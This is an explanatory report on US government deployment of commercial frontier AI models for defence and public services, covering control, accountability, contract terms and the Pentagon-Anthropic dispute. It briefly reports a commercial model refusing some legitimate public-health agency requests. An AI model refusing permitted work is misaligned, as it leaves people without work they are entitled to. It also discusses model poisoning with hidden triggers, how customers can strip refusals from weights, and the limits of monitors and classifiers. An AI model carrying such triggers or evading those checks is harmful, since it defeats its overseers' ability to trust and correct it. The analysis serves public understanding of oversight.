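# Deploying capable AI systems for national security and public services: control and accountability

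## The parties, the systems, and what control and accountability mean

Governments use general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) models to sift intelligence, plan logistics, defend computer networks and process paperwork. Private companies build most of these models and usually attach conditions to their use. A government that adopts a company's model cannot easily inspect it, and the company has a customer that keeps much of its work secret. Officials, companies, legislators and courts disagree about who should decide what the model does and who must answer for it when it contributes to harm. The disagreement has been most public in the United States.

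The American names keep changing. The Trump administration calls the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon) the Department of War, although an official change needs an act of Congress (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). In September 2026 President Trump also told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office then became the Super Intelligence Office, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*. Its programmes carried on as before.

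### Models, weights and classified networks

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok run on frontier models. They take a written request and produce text, code or images. Vincent describes the output as "convincing but not always correct".

A model consists mostly of its weights, a very large set of numbers. The developer, the company that trains the model, produces the weights by running huge quantities of text through the system and adjusting the numbers until the output improves. The finished weights are a file, and anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run the model or train it further without the developer's help or knowledge. Some developers guard the file and sell access to the model, while others publish the file for anyone to download, which makes the model open-weight.

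Safeguards are technical measures that limit what a model does. The developer builds some into the model's weights by training it to decline certain requests, and engineers call each such response a refusal. Others are separate programs that filter requests and answers, and whoever runs them can loosen them or switch them off. A usage policy, by contrast, is the developer's written rules on what customers may do, and it can stop a customer only if someone notices a breach and acts on it.

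Much government work takes place on classified networks, which the state keeps separate from the public internet. The United States has three main classification levels, confidential, secret and top secret, according to the German broadcaster DW. The Pentagon also sorts its cloud computing by "Impact Level". Level 5 is the highest for sensitive but unclassified data. Level 6 covers information classified up to secret, as Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026) explains, and Level 7 covers more tightly restricted material.

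### How far deployment has gone

In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Google, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI contracts worth up to $200 million each (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). The contracts were for "agentic" work, in which a model carries out a series of steps, such as searching files and operating other software, rather than answering one question as a chatbot would. The Pentagon did not name the missions. The four contracts could cost at most $800 million in total, and actual spending may be far lower.

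On 1 May 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements to put commercial AI on its classified networks at Levels 6 and 7. The Straits Times' *Pentagon reaches agreements with 7 leading AI companies* (2026) names SpaceX (which now includes xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. Reports differ on how many companies signed because Oracle joined the list a few hours after the first press release (Breaking Defense, 2026). Anthropic was not on the list because the Pentagon had already excluded it as a supply-chain risk in a dispute over limits on use.

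The final release, the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, describes all eight as "frontier artificial intelligence companies", but they do quite different jobs and the label fits some of them loosely. Nvidia chiefly designs chips, and Oracle and Amazon Web Services chiefly rent out computing. Reflection had not yet released a model to the public, as Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) pointed out two months later in *Letter to DoD re AI contracts*.

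Most counts of users come from GenAI.mil, the platform through which the Pentagon has offered its staff commercial models since December 2025. Department officials estimated that about 80,000 of its people used AI before the launch. The Department of War (2026) reports that over 1.3 million people had used the platform by May 2026 and over 1.6 million by late June. In September the department's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, put weekly users at up to 2 million, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official*.

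The totals for May and June count everyone who had ever logged in, while Stanley's counts users in a single week, so they need to be compared with care. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, claimed in June that 1.5 million people out of 3.5 million were "using AI every day". That is hard to reconcile with the department's own total two weeks later, because nearly everyone who had ever tried the platform would have to be a daily user. The headline figure in Harper (2026), *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*, may be a better guide to how many people rely on it. The Pentagon also included its 1.3 million figure in the announcement about classified networks, but the models on GenAI.mil are cleared for Level 5, which is unclassified. The announcement gives no figure for how many people use frontier models on secret networks.

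Much of the work is clerical. The platform's version of ChatGPT supports planning, policy, logistics and administration. An Army chatbot helps recruiters find out which waiver an applicant needs. MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* reports an Army captain's estimate that a tool built by the captain's own team cut a cyber task from 100 hours to 15.

### One request and the parties behind it

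Suppose an analyst at a military command asks a model on a secret network to summarise the available intelligence on a warehouse complex outside a port. At least five parties contributed to the summary the analyst receives.

The developer trained the model months earlier. The developer's choices affect how the model treats doubtful reports compared with firm ones in the summary, how often it flags gaps, and whether it refuses the request.

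A cloud host runs the servers. It can be the developer itself, as with Google, or a different company. On a classified network, the host needs security approval, cleared buildings and accounts. The Pentagon has not settled how to grant these. In October 2026, Michael ordered a study of how vendors obtain authorisation and how they might access customers' data on such networks, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Orders Review of Commercial AI, Cloud on Classified Networks*.

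The next party is the integrator, a contractor that builds the model into a larger system. In this case it connected the model to the command's databases, wrote the standing instructions that accompany every request, and decided which files the search covers. This work matters a great deal because the model can only summarise the documents that reach it. Integration is also a large business. In July 2026 the Pentagon gave Accenture Federal Services an $821 million order for integration work on a single data platform.

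The agency, here the command and the department above it, is the deployer. It chooses the model, decides whether to test it, hands out accounts and sets the rules on what a summary may be used to support. In the letter, Warren asked the Pentagon how it picks a model for a given use and what tests it runs to compare the accuracy of different providers' models.

The analyst is the operator. She can check the summary against the underlying reports or pass it on unchecked. Even a correct summary can cause trouble, because it may be more sensitive than any of its sources. Garrett Lee, a sales executive in the security division of Broadcom, a chip and software company, gave MeriTalk the example of a model that combines maintenance schedules, supply data and deployment plans into an assessment of which units are weakest. No single source file contained that assessment. Lee has a commercial interest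 in security concerns, but his point is valid regardless.

The summary concerns a further group, the people who work at the warehouse or live beside it, who will probably never learn that anyone made the request. Superior officers, military lawyers, inspectors, auditors, legislative committees and courts oversee the five. A public service has much the same chain, with a caseworker in place of the analyst and a benefit claimant's file in place of the warehouse. The developer, host and integrator might even be the same firms. Unlike the people at the warehouse, the claimant at least receives a decision and may be able to appeal it.

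### Three forms of control

Control is the practical power to decide what a system does, to change it, or to stop it. This power can be technical, contractual or legal, and different parties hold each kind.

Technical control belongs to whoever has direct access to the system's components. A party with the weights can retrain the model, the operator of the servers can shut it down or replace it with another version, and the integrator can rewrite its standing instructions. Each is able to act without permission, even when contracts or rules require it.

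Contractual control relies on promises. A developer may forbid certain uses, or it may accept an "all lawful uses" clause, which lets the government use the system for anything the law permits, even if the developer's usage policy forbids it. A promise is most useful to a party that can detect a breach, and a developer may struggle to do so on a secret network it cannot see into.

Legal control rests on statutes, regulations and official orders. The government has an advantage over every other customer because it can make or invoke rules that bind its supplier. For instance, it can formally find that a company poses a supply-chain risk and exclude it from contracts. But this legal power doesn't give the state the skill to retrain the company's model. Likewise, a developer may understand its model perfectly and still have no say in how the military uses it.

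### Accountability

In everyday use, "accountability" often means little more than good behaviour. Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, complained in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) that the word had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions" and proposed a narrower meaning that one can check against facts. He was writing about the European Union, but his definition is not specific to it.

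Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor can be a person or an organisation, and the forum can be a superior, a parliament, a court, an audit office or a journalist. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The definition requires all of these elements.

Scholars disagree about whether accountability requires the last element, the possibility of consequences. Some think that reporting and debate are enough, but Bovens argues that without possible consequences an actor is merely handing out information. He avoids the word "sanctions" because an ombudsman often cannot punish anyone and still gets people redress. The consequences may also come from a different body than the one that asked the questions, as when auditors expose a failing and parliament then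 puts pressure on the minister.

A recent American case fits this pattern. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reported a finding by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive for Congress, that the Pentagon's responsible AI division had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026. Officials told the auditors that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during a reorganisation, and the auditors recommended that the department address the shortage. The department was the actor and the auditors were the forum, which heard an explanation and reached a judgement. Whether any consequences follow now depends largely on Congress.

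Publishing information is also not enough to meet the definition, because no particular forum has to examine it. A company that describes its safety measures on its website chooses what to include, and readers have no way to question it there. The same is true of a ministry that issues a press release. Warren objected that the Pentagon had offered the volume of employees' AI use as evidence of success while giving Congress almost no information about the terms of its contracts. A single senator's questions, like those in her letter, amount to accountability only if the department has to answer them and could face consequences for refusing.

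Bovens treats accountability as one form of control among many. Orders, budgets and laws also direct conduct, mostly in advance, whereas accountability comes afterward, although people who expect to be questioned tend to behave accordingly. So a party can have control without accountability, or the reverse. The engineer who decided which databases the warehouse search covers had a good deal of control over the summary, but quite possibly no forum outside his own company will ever ask him about it. The Secretary of Defense has never seen the summary but must answer to Congress for what the command does with it. The analyst is somewhere in between, because she answers to her superiors for a text that she can check, but she cannot inspect how it was produced.

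### The problem of many hands

Suppose now that the summary left out a recent report that displaced families had moved into one of the warehouses, and a commander relied on the summary without knowing this. Who is responsible? The model may have received the report and omitted it, or the integrator's search may never have retrieved it. The agency may have skipped the test that would have revealed the weakness. Responsibility may also lie with the analyst, who was in a hurry.

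Many officials contribute in many ways to what a government does, so it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible, a difficulty the political theorist Dennis Thompson named in 1980. Bovens adds that people move on before their decisions take effect, which leaves organisations acting on "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions". Representative Don Bacon made a similar complaint about the Pentagon at a May 2025 hearing on its use of AI. He said the department had plenty of principals but "too little clarity in who is responsible for what", Military Times reported.

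Bovens describes four ways in which a forum can respond, and each has a drawback in the warehouse case. The forum can hold the organisation as a whole to account, which avoids having to identify the individuals responsible, but here several organisations are involved and each can blame another. It can hold the person at the top responsible for everyone, as is usual in politics, but here that is the Secretary, who had no part in the error. It can hold any member of the group answerable for everything the group did, which is quick but, for most purposes, unjust. Or it can judge each person by his or her own contribution.

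In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, Thompson argues that hierarchical and collective accounts of responsibility both distort what responsibility means, and that personal responsibility should rest on causal and volitional criteria. Roughly, this makes a person responsible if their act or omission contributed to the outcome and they acted knowingly and freely.

That seems fair, but applying it takes a lot of evidence. Thompson had officials within a government in mind. The warehouse case also involves separate companies, joined by contracts, and no person wrote the faulty sentence. To apply the causal test, an investigator would have to know which version of the model ran, what instructions came with the request and which files the search returned. Those records could be spread across the developer, the host, the integrator and the command, and some of the people who understand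 them best may lack clearance to see them.

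## Where the model runs and what its developer can still see or change

An investigator trying to explain the faulty warehouse summary would first have to find out whose computers the model ran on. The operator of those computers usually holds the records, and the developer may be unable to see them. Governments get models in roughly five ways, and each leaves the developer with a different amount of technical control.

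### Five forms of deployment

When a developer offers a model to the public through its own service, requests travel over the internet to servers that the developer runs or rents. The developer can log requests, filter answers, replace the model quickly or close accounts. The commercial version of Claude, Anthropic's model, has real-time safeguards that detect activity the company considers harmful and sometimes intervene, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Restrictions on a commercial model can also obstruct legitimate work. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version rather than one built for government. Anthropic learned of the problem and worked with the government and partner companies to fix it.

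A government region of a commercial cloud is a group of data centres that a cloud company reserves for public agencies, under stricter security rules. In June 2025, Claude received approval for this kind of hosting up to the Pentagon's Level 5. The cloud company runs the servers, and the contract determines whether the developer receives any logs. A developer that is also the cloud company keeps more control.

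To deploy a model on a third party's classified cloud, the developer gives the host a copy, and the host runs it. The Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, through partner companies' platforms since March 2025. Claude Gov includes a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score, but the monitor cannot block anything and Anthropic cannot read the scores. Anthropic's usage policy still formally applies, but the company has no technical means of enforcing it there.

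A customer may also hold the weights on its own hardware in a server room, ship, vehicle or weapon. Engineers call hardware at the point of use an "edge device". This arrangement appeals to militaries because the model keeps working when communications fail. But a customer with the weights can also retrain the model and remove its refusals, and any records stay on a device that may not survive the mission.

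Open weights give anyone who downloads them the same technical power. The developer can publish a better version later but cannot recall the old one.

The table shows the usual position for each form. Contracts can change a good deal of it, especially for the two kinds of cloud.

| Form of deployment | Who can read requests | Who can update the model | Who runs filters | Who can withdraw access | Who can investigate an incident |
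|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's public service | Developer; the customer sees its own | Developer, at any time | Developer | Developer, at once | Developer, from its own logs |
| Government region of a commercial cloud | Agency; host or developer if the contract allows | Developer supplies a version, host installs it | Host or developer, by agreement | Host; developer through the host | Agency and host; developer if they share logs |
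| Classified cloud run by a third party | Agency and its cleared contractors | Developer supplies a version; host and agency test and install it | Host or agency; OpenAI says it runs its own | Agency or host; developer can only withhold later versions | Agency and host; cleared developer staff if the agency admits them |
| Customer's own hardware | Customer | Customer, which can also retrain it | Customer | Customer; developer can only withhold later versions | Customer, if the device kept records |
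| Open weights | Whoever runs the copy | Whoever runs the copy | Whoever runs the copy, if anyone | Nobody, for copies already downloaded | Whoever runs the copy; developer can only test its own |

A developer in a dispute with a classified customer can refuse to supply the next version, but the installed copy keeps running. The customer can remove it, though this may take time. When President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products on 27 February 2026, the Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude immediately and the Treasury removed it within about a week. The Pentagon gave its components 180 days, presumably because Claude was more deeply embedded in their work.

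### How a new model reaches a classified network

The best public description of an update comes from a sworn declaration to the California court by Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector. He is an interested witness, but the government did not contradict him on these points and relied on his account of the testing in its own argument.

1. Anthropic trains a new model. Ordinary software often receives patches that change part of a program, whereas a new Claude model replaces the old one completely.
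2. Anthropic delivers the model to the Pentagon or to a main contractor. Its part in the deployment ends there, apart from answering questions and responding to feedback.
3. The cloud providers and the Pentagon test the model's security and behaviour. They give it prompts that imitate real tasks and compare the answers with baseline results and with human responses. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises these tests.
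4. The government approves the model for operational use.
5. The new model goes into service. From then on it is static, meaning that its weights stay the same until the next replacement, and Anthropic cannot reach in to alter it.

Anthropic cannot see the Pentagon's prompts either, so it learns how the model performs only from what the Pentagon, the host or an integrator chooses to tell it. This can cause problems. Before the dispute became public, an Anthropic executive spoke about Claude's use in a military operation to a company that supplies the Pentagon with operational software. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, later cited the comment as evidence that Anthropic's leaders had questioned whether it was proper to use Claude in the operation. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California could not tell from the record whether the executive was worried about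 Claude's abilities, the law, morality or something else. Anthropic had told the Pentagon before the exclusion that it had no objection to the use. A developer that could observe the system directly would have had less need to raise the matter with an intermediary, and the Pentagon might have had less reason to infer an objection.

### The dispute over remote alteration and shutdown

Michael set out the Pentagon's technical case in a four-page memorandum dated 2 March 2026. He warned that Anthropic could "attempt to disable" Claude or alter its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". He also described Claude as a black box that might contain backdoors, which are hidden means of access or hidden behaviours. In a sworn declaration on 17 March, he called it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter or shut off the model before or during an operation. In his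 next declaration, a week later, he omitted this claim and discussed only the risk from updates.

Anthropic was also challenging a second exclusion order, issued under a different statute, before the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court. In April the court asked both sides whether, and how, the company could affect its models before or after delivery. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) says that after delivery the company had "no back door or remote kill switch", that its staff could not log into a Pentagon system to change or disable a running model, and that it could not operate any monitoring tools there. Michael submitted a further declaration listing ways he thought Anthropic could influence Claude before and after delivery. One of them evidently involved Anthropic engineers with security clearances. The company replied that only the Pentagon could give those engineers access,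 and that they would work under the Pentagon's oversight.

The two sides agree on more than this exchange suggests. Anthropic accepts that, like any developer, it can influence a model before the Pentagon puts it into operation. In the California case, government lawyers eventually argued that real-time access was "not DoW's true concern" and that the threat was "model poisoning", in which Anthropic would deliberately corrupt a new version before handing it over. The argument in Washington also shifted away from real-time control. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas, who suggested at the May hearing setting aside "the kill switch in real time" because the government would still be concerned about an unpredictable model. Sharon Swingle, for the government, said the main issue was trust.

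The courts split on whether the exclusions were lawful. The California court ruled for Anthropic in August, and in September the Washington court upheld the exclusion it was reviewing, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The technical claims are separate from the legal question, and some are much easier to check than others.

Live access is the easiest to check. The Pentagon and the host can look for outside connections, list every account and read the access logs. Outsiders can do none of this on a classified network, so the public has to rely on what the parties told the courts. The Pentagon could look for a back door and had every reason to produce evidence of one, but the California court found nothing in the record that described one, even in general terms. I would not treat Anthropic's word alone as proof, but the Pentagon's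 failure to contradict it makes it considerably more credible.

The Pentagon can also check whether the weights have changed since installation. An engineer runs the file through a mathematical function that produces a short fingerprint, which will be different if the file has been altered. Michael also worried about "drift", meaning that Claude might degrade as Anthropic introduced new data. A matching fingerprint would show that nobody had changed the model, but its answers could still be worse than before if the integrator had rewritten the standing instructions or the model's knowledge had become outdated since training.

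Poisoning is much harder to rule out. Testers can try thousands of prompts, but a corrupted model might behave normally until a request contained a particular phrase or date, and engineers cannot yet read a model's weights well enough to be sure there is no such trigger. The California court criticised the government for never explaining why its own testing would miss such a defect. That was a fair criticism of the government's evidence, although a model that passes its tests may still be unsafe. The difficulty applies to every supplier. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other black-box model, and the court pointed out that many defence software vendors could slip unwanted functions into an update.

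The remaining question is what Anthropic intends, which inspecting the software cannot settle. Anthropic argued that a saboteur would have quietly accepted the Pentagon's terms instead of disputing them in public. This is a reasonable point about motive, but it cannot reassure a customer who fears what a supplier might do after relations break down.

### OpenAI's arrangement for classified use

OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February, the day the government moved against Anthropic. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes a deployment that would give the company much more technical control than Anthropic had. The models would run only in the cloud, not on edge devices. OpenAI would run and update its own "safety stack", including classifiers (programs that score requests or answers for prohibited content). Engineers with security clearances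 would work alongside the customer, with cleared safety researchers "in the loop".

Part of this was still only planned. Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department* cites a New York Times report that OpenAI was not yet on the Amazon cloud the government uses.

OpenAI said that, unlike OpenAI itself, other developers had reduced their safeguards and relied mainly on usage policies. The California court's description of Claude Gov partly supports this contrast, since Claude Gov's monitor cannot intervene and its usage policy is purely contractual. Anthropic says Claude Gov still has safeguards, but different ones from the commercial version.

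The arrangement is hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's case against Anthropic. A company that runs and updates filters on a live system can, at least in principle, interfere with that system, and Michael had named interference during operations as a reason to exclude Anthropic. The Pentagon may have cared less about this technical power than about who held it and on what terms, and OpenAI had agreed to "all lawful purposes". Another possible explanation is that the Pentagon would control the filters more tightly in practice than OpenAI's description implies.

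OpenAI claims that its architecture will let it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines, which include mass domestic surveillance and the direction of autonomous weapons. Classifiers could probably catch a blatant request, but they would struggle when the judgment depends on facts outside the text. For example, if an analyst asks the model to match two lists of telephone numbers, a classifier may be unable to determine whether the numbers belong to Americans or what legal authority the analyst has. OpenAI also does not explain whether its classifiers can block a request or only flag it, who receives the flags, or whether the Pentagon must approve each new classifier before installation, so outsiders cannot tell how much OpenAI could verify or what it could do about a breach.

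The company also claims that a cloud-only deployment could not power fully autonomous weapons, because these would need a model on an edge device. This is persuasive for a drone that has to choose targets after losing its radio link, but less so for a weapon that stays connected, or for a system in which a cloud model selects targets and sends them to a fairly simple weapon.

### What isolation protects and what it hides

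Armed forces have good reasons to limit what developers can see or change. The questions an intelligence agency asks reveal what it is investigating, and if a developer could read them, so could a disloyal employee or a foreign service that had broken into the developer's systems. A commander also cannot rely on a tool that a supplier might switch off during a contract dispute, or that stops working when a cable fails. According to Anthropic, the isolation of the Pentagon's networks had already removed the danger of a remote shutdown.

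The drawback of running a model on a classified network is that faults are harder to find. A developer running a public service can notice the same error across many customers and correct it for all of them, but on a classified network, the analyst who notices an error may be the only person who knows about it. If Claude had written the warehouse summary, Anthropic would not have known that the summary left out the displaced families, and could not have checked whether the fault lay in the model or in the search that supplied its material.

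Anthropic told the California court that, outside the negotiations over usage limits, it had received only positive feedback from government customers about Claude's performance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that he knew of no instance in which the company's restrictions had obstructed a military operation. Both statements may well be true, but Anthropic is poorly placed to know because it cannot see the requests, and a lack of complaints from a customer whose work is secret is weak evidence that everything works.

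Deliberate misuse is harder to discover than malfunctions like bad summaries, which analysts have a reason to report. An official who uses a model for unlawful surveillance has a reason to hide it, and if the official's superiors approve, the agency's own monitoring may not help much. A developer with access could also watch for misuse, but it would be an unelected overseer with its own commercial interests and political views.

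### Signed versions, logs and cleared reviewers

Some technical and organisational measures can recover part of what isolation hides without opening the network to the developer.

The simplest way to verify which model is running is for the developer to attach a cryptographic signature to the weights of each version. The host checks the signature before loading the file and again at intervals. The Pentagon can then confirm that the model in service is the one it tested, and the developer can show after an incident whether the model at fault was its release. However, a signature does not show whether the original model was sound, so it cannot protect against poisoning by the developer. It also does not cover the integrator's instructions, the databases or the filters unless someone signs those as well. And a customer that holds the weights can run an altered copy without a signature.

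Logs can record more of the system's daily use. The customer can log each request and answer, the model version, the standing instructions and the files the search returned, and keep the log on the classified network. An investigator could then establish whether the report about the displaced families reached the model. Claude Gov's risk scores are a modest start, since they could help someone inside the government find the prompts most worth reading, but someone still has to read them. The agency that keeps the log may also be the one that misused the system, and it may delete entries or never record them. Even a complete log ends with the model's answer and cannot show what a commander did with it.

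Cleared reviewers could read those logs on the developer's behalf. This is feasible in principle, since Anthropic obtained a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and OpenAI has promised cleared safety researchers. A reviewer who knows the model well might recognise a malfunction that the agency's staff would take for an ordinary mistake. But the agency still decides whom to admit and which records to show them, and a handful of people can read only a small sample of the traffic on a busy network. Anthropic also described its own cleared engineers as working "solely to do the Department's bidding", which is closer to technical support than to inspection. A reviewer who found a serious breach could report it inside the agency, but secrecy rules might prevent her from telling her employer enough for it to act.

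## What the contracts permit and how limits on use are enforced

A cleared reviewer who reads a classified system's logs can report a breach only if a contract forbids the use she has found. A developer's usage policy binds only customers who have agreed to it. Members of the public agree when they open an account, but a government department has the lawyers and bargaining power to ask the developer to leave the policy out of its contract.

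### From usage policy to contract term

The simplest way to make a usage policy binding is to name it in the contract and make compliance a condition of the licence. US federal buyers normally acquire commercial software under the seller's customary licence if it is consistent with federal law and meets the government's needs, so a policy can become part of a government contract with little negotiation. The parties can also write specific limits into the contract. Officials may prefer this because a developer can change its policy unilaterally but needs the customer's consent to change a signed agreement.

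The main contract can also override a usage policy. Government contracts often state which document prevails if two of them conflict. If the main contract permits every lawful use and prevails over the policy, the policy's prohibitions on lawful uses have no effect. When a department gets the model through an integrator, the developer's contract is with the integrator. If the integrator doesn't pass the limits on, the developer may have no direct claim against the department.

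Anthropic's 2025 contract with the Pentagon apparently prohibited domestic mass surveillance and the use of autonomous weapons without a human in the "kill chain", the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it. The commentator thezvi (2026) was confident of this in *A Tale of Three Contracts*, but he had not seen the contract's text. Part of his account is doubtful, because he described monitors that could refuse requests, whereas the California court found that Claude Gov's monitor cannot block anything.

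### The July 2025 agreements

More is known about what the companies promised to do. Through a lawsuit, the news site The Intercept and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology obtained over 400 pages of contract documents, many heavily redacted. According to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026), Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI agreed to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting".

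All four agreements required an exchange of information. The companies would advise the Pentagon on its AI strategy and brief it on how their models performed and what they might do next. They would also send engineers and policy experts to tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through a simulated crisis. In return, the Pentagon could share test datasets, plans for adopting AI, and briefings on military missions and threats. Google also had to report on how adversaries use AI and lead seminars on responsible deployment.

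The companies also had to forecast the risks of future models. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that this gave companies a conflict of interest and that the public needed independent assessments. Her objection is reasonable, although a developer may know of a weakness before any outsider does. The requirement also does not prevent the Pentagon from commissioning its own tests.

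Sophia Goodfriend, who researches military AI at Cambridge, thought the papers cast doubt on the companies' "red lines", the uses they say they will never allow. She pointed out that the companies had agreed to refine models for areas including "autonomous systems". That phrase can also mean unarmed vehicles or software agents, so it does not show that any company agreed to build a weapon that selects its own targets. But the papers do show that the companies were helping to adapt their models to military work, which involves them more closely than selling a finished product would.

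An amendment to OpenAI's agreement, dated 27 February 2026, lets the company place engineers in "warfighting support settings" such as combatant commands, the headquarters that direct US operations. It also has a section called "System Oversight", which the government redacted completely. The released papers for Google and xAI contain no such section, but their equivalent agreements for classified networks, which the government has not yet released, may contain one.

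### The "any lawful use" policy

The Pentagon already had a policy on developers' limits when it was negotiating these amendments. On 9 January 2026, the department issued three memoranda on AI, data and innovation (Holland & Knight, *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*, 2026). One of them, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026), required models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days, by 8 July.

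Under this language, which the companies usually call an "all lawful uses" clause, an officer planning a new application asks military lawyers whether the law allows it, rather than checking whether the developer's usage policy does. For the Pentagon, the practical advantage is that one set of rules applies to every supplier's model. The disadvantage is that the clause protects people only as far as the law does, and legislators wrote much of that law before anyone could analyse a whole population's records cheaply.

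Jeremy Lewin, a senior State Department official, said that xAI had agreed to the same terms as OpenAI and that Anthropic had rejected this "compromise", according to Engadget. He said the contracts refer to existing legal authorities and include agreed safety mechanisms.

There is less evidence about the terms for the other companies that joined the classified-network agreements in May. The Pentagon announced that their tools were for "lawful operational use", and The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an "AI-first fighting force"* presumed that the rest had accepted OpenAI's terms. But the terms may well differ. According to Altoona Mirror's *Pentagon to use AI on classified systems after tech deals* (2026), one unnamed company said its agreement required human oversight in certain situations. A Pentagon official told the Miami Herald that some of the companies did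 not yet have formal contracts.

### The clause for civilian agencies

Civilian agencies buy much of their technology through the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency, which considered a similar rule. Its March 2026 draft clause would have given the government an irrevocable licence to use a contractor's AI system for any lawful government purpose, according to ExecutiveGov's *GSA Memo Sets Data Safeguarding Rules for Contractor LLMs* (2026). The draft would also have overridden the seller's terms of sale and service, according to *AI for Government* (2026) by the law firm Crowell & Moring.

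Industry objected. In June, GSA limited the licence to the purposes and scope of work in each contract or order, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). GSA issued the final clause on 28 September, and it took effect on 19 October. It covers purchases in which a language model is a "material feature" and handles government data, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026). The clause is a "class deviation", a departure from GSA's regulations that serves as policy until the agency withdraws it or completes formal rulemaking with public comment.

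The final clause takes precedence over conflicting contractor policies and terms of service, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. A developer's ban on a particular application may still apply, because the clause deals mostly with the handling of government data and overrides only terms that conflict with it.

### The wordings side by side

Anthropic asked for two exceptions to "any lawful use". The table compares them with the Pentagon's standard language and the terms OpenAI published. The Anthropic entries give its negotiating position because the contract language is not public.

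| Terms | Surveillance | Weapons and other decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon standard, January 2026 | Any lawful use | Any lawful use |
| Anthropic's exceptions | No mass surveillance of Americans | No fully autonomous weapons |
| OpenAI, February 2026 | No "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, "as consistent with" listed laws and orders | No independent direction of autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control; a similar limit for other high-stakes decisions |
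| OpenAI, additions of March 2026 | No intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including through bought personal data | No published change |

OpenAI made the March additions after a public backlash against the deal. It said the department had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement.

### "Human responsibility" and "human oversight"

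Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the agreement reflected a principle of "human responsibility for the use of force", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* (2026). Anthropic had asked for human oversight, which requires someone who follows the attack and can stop it. A commander can take responsibility without such oversight by launching a group of drones and answering afterwards for whatever they hit. Responsibility in Altman's sense is therefore close to what Bovens calls accountability, while oversight is a form of control.

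OpenAI's published contract language contains neither phrase. It bars its models from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or department policy "requires human control". The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons calls for an "appropriate" level of human judgement over the use of force but does not define "appropriate", as The Decoder's *The Pentagon-OpenAI-Anthropic fallout comes down to three words* points out. If no rule requires human control of a particular weapon, OpenAI's limit does not apply to it. Anthropic's exception would still apply, but the parties would have to agree on what "fully autonomous" means.

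The rules can also change. The January memorandum created a board that meets monthly and can waive requirements not set by statute, and it listed testing and certification among the possible "blockers" to fast deployment. In June, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update its directive on autonomous weapons within 90 days (The White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026).

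OpenAI says its contract refers to surveillance and weapons rules "as they exist today", so later changes to those rules would not loosen the limits on its models. The published text only partly supports this. It dates the weapons directive 25 January 2023, but only in a sentence about testing. The limit on directing weapons mentions "Department policy" without a date, which a Pentagon lawyer could reasonably read as the policy in force when the weapon is used.

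### "Consistent with applicable laws"

The March terms begin by barring the Pentagon, "consistent with applicable laws", from intentionally using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon could argue that the quoted phrase allows any surveillance the law permits. OpenAI could reply that the ban covers even lawful surveillance, and that the phrase refers to the laws as the reason for the ban.

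OpenAI's reading seems stronger for the March additions. Courts generally prefer an interpretation that gives every term some effect, and the additions would have none if they only promised to obey the law, because the contract already limits use to lawful purposes. The explicit mention of bought data also supports this reading, since it would have been largely unnecessary if the law already settled the matter.

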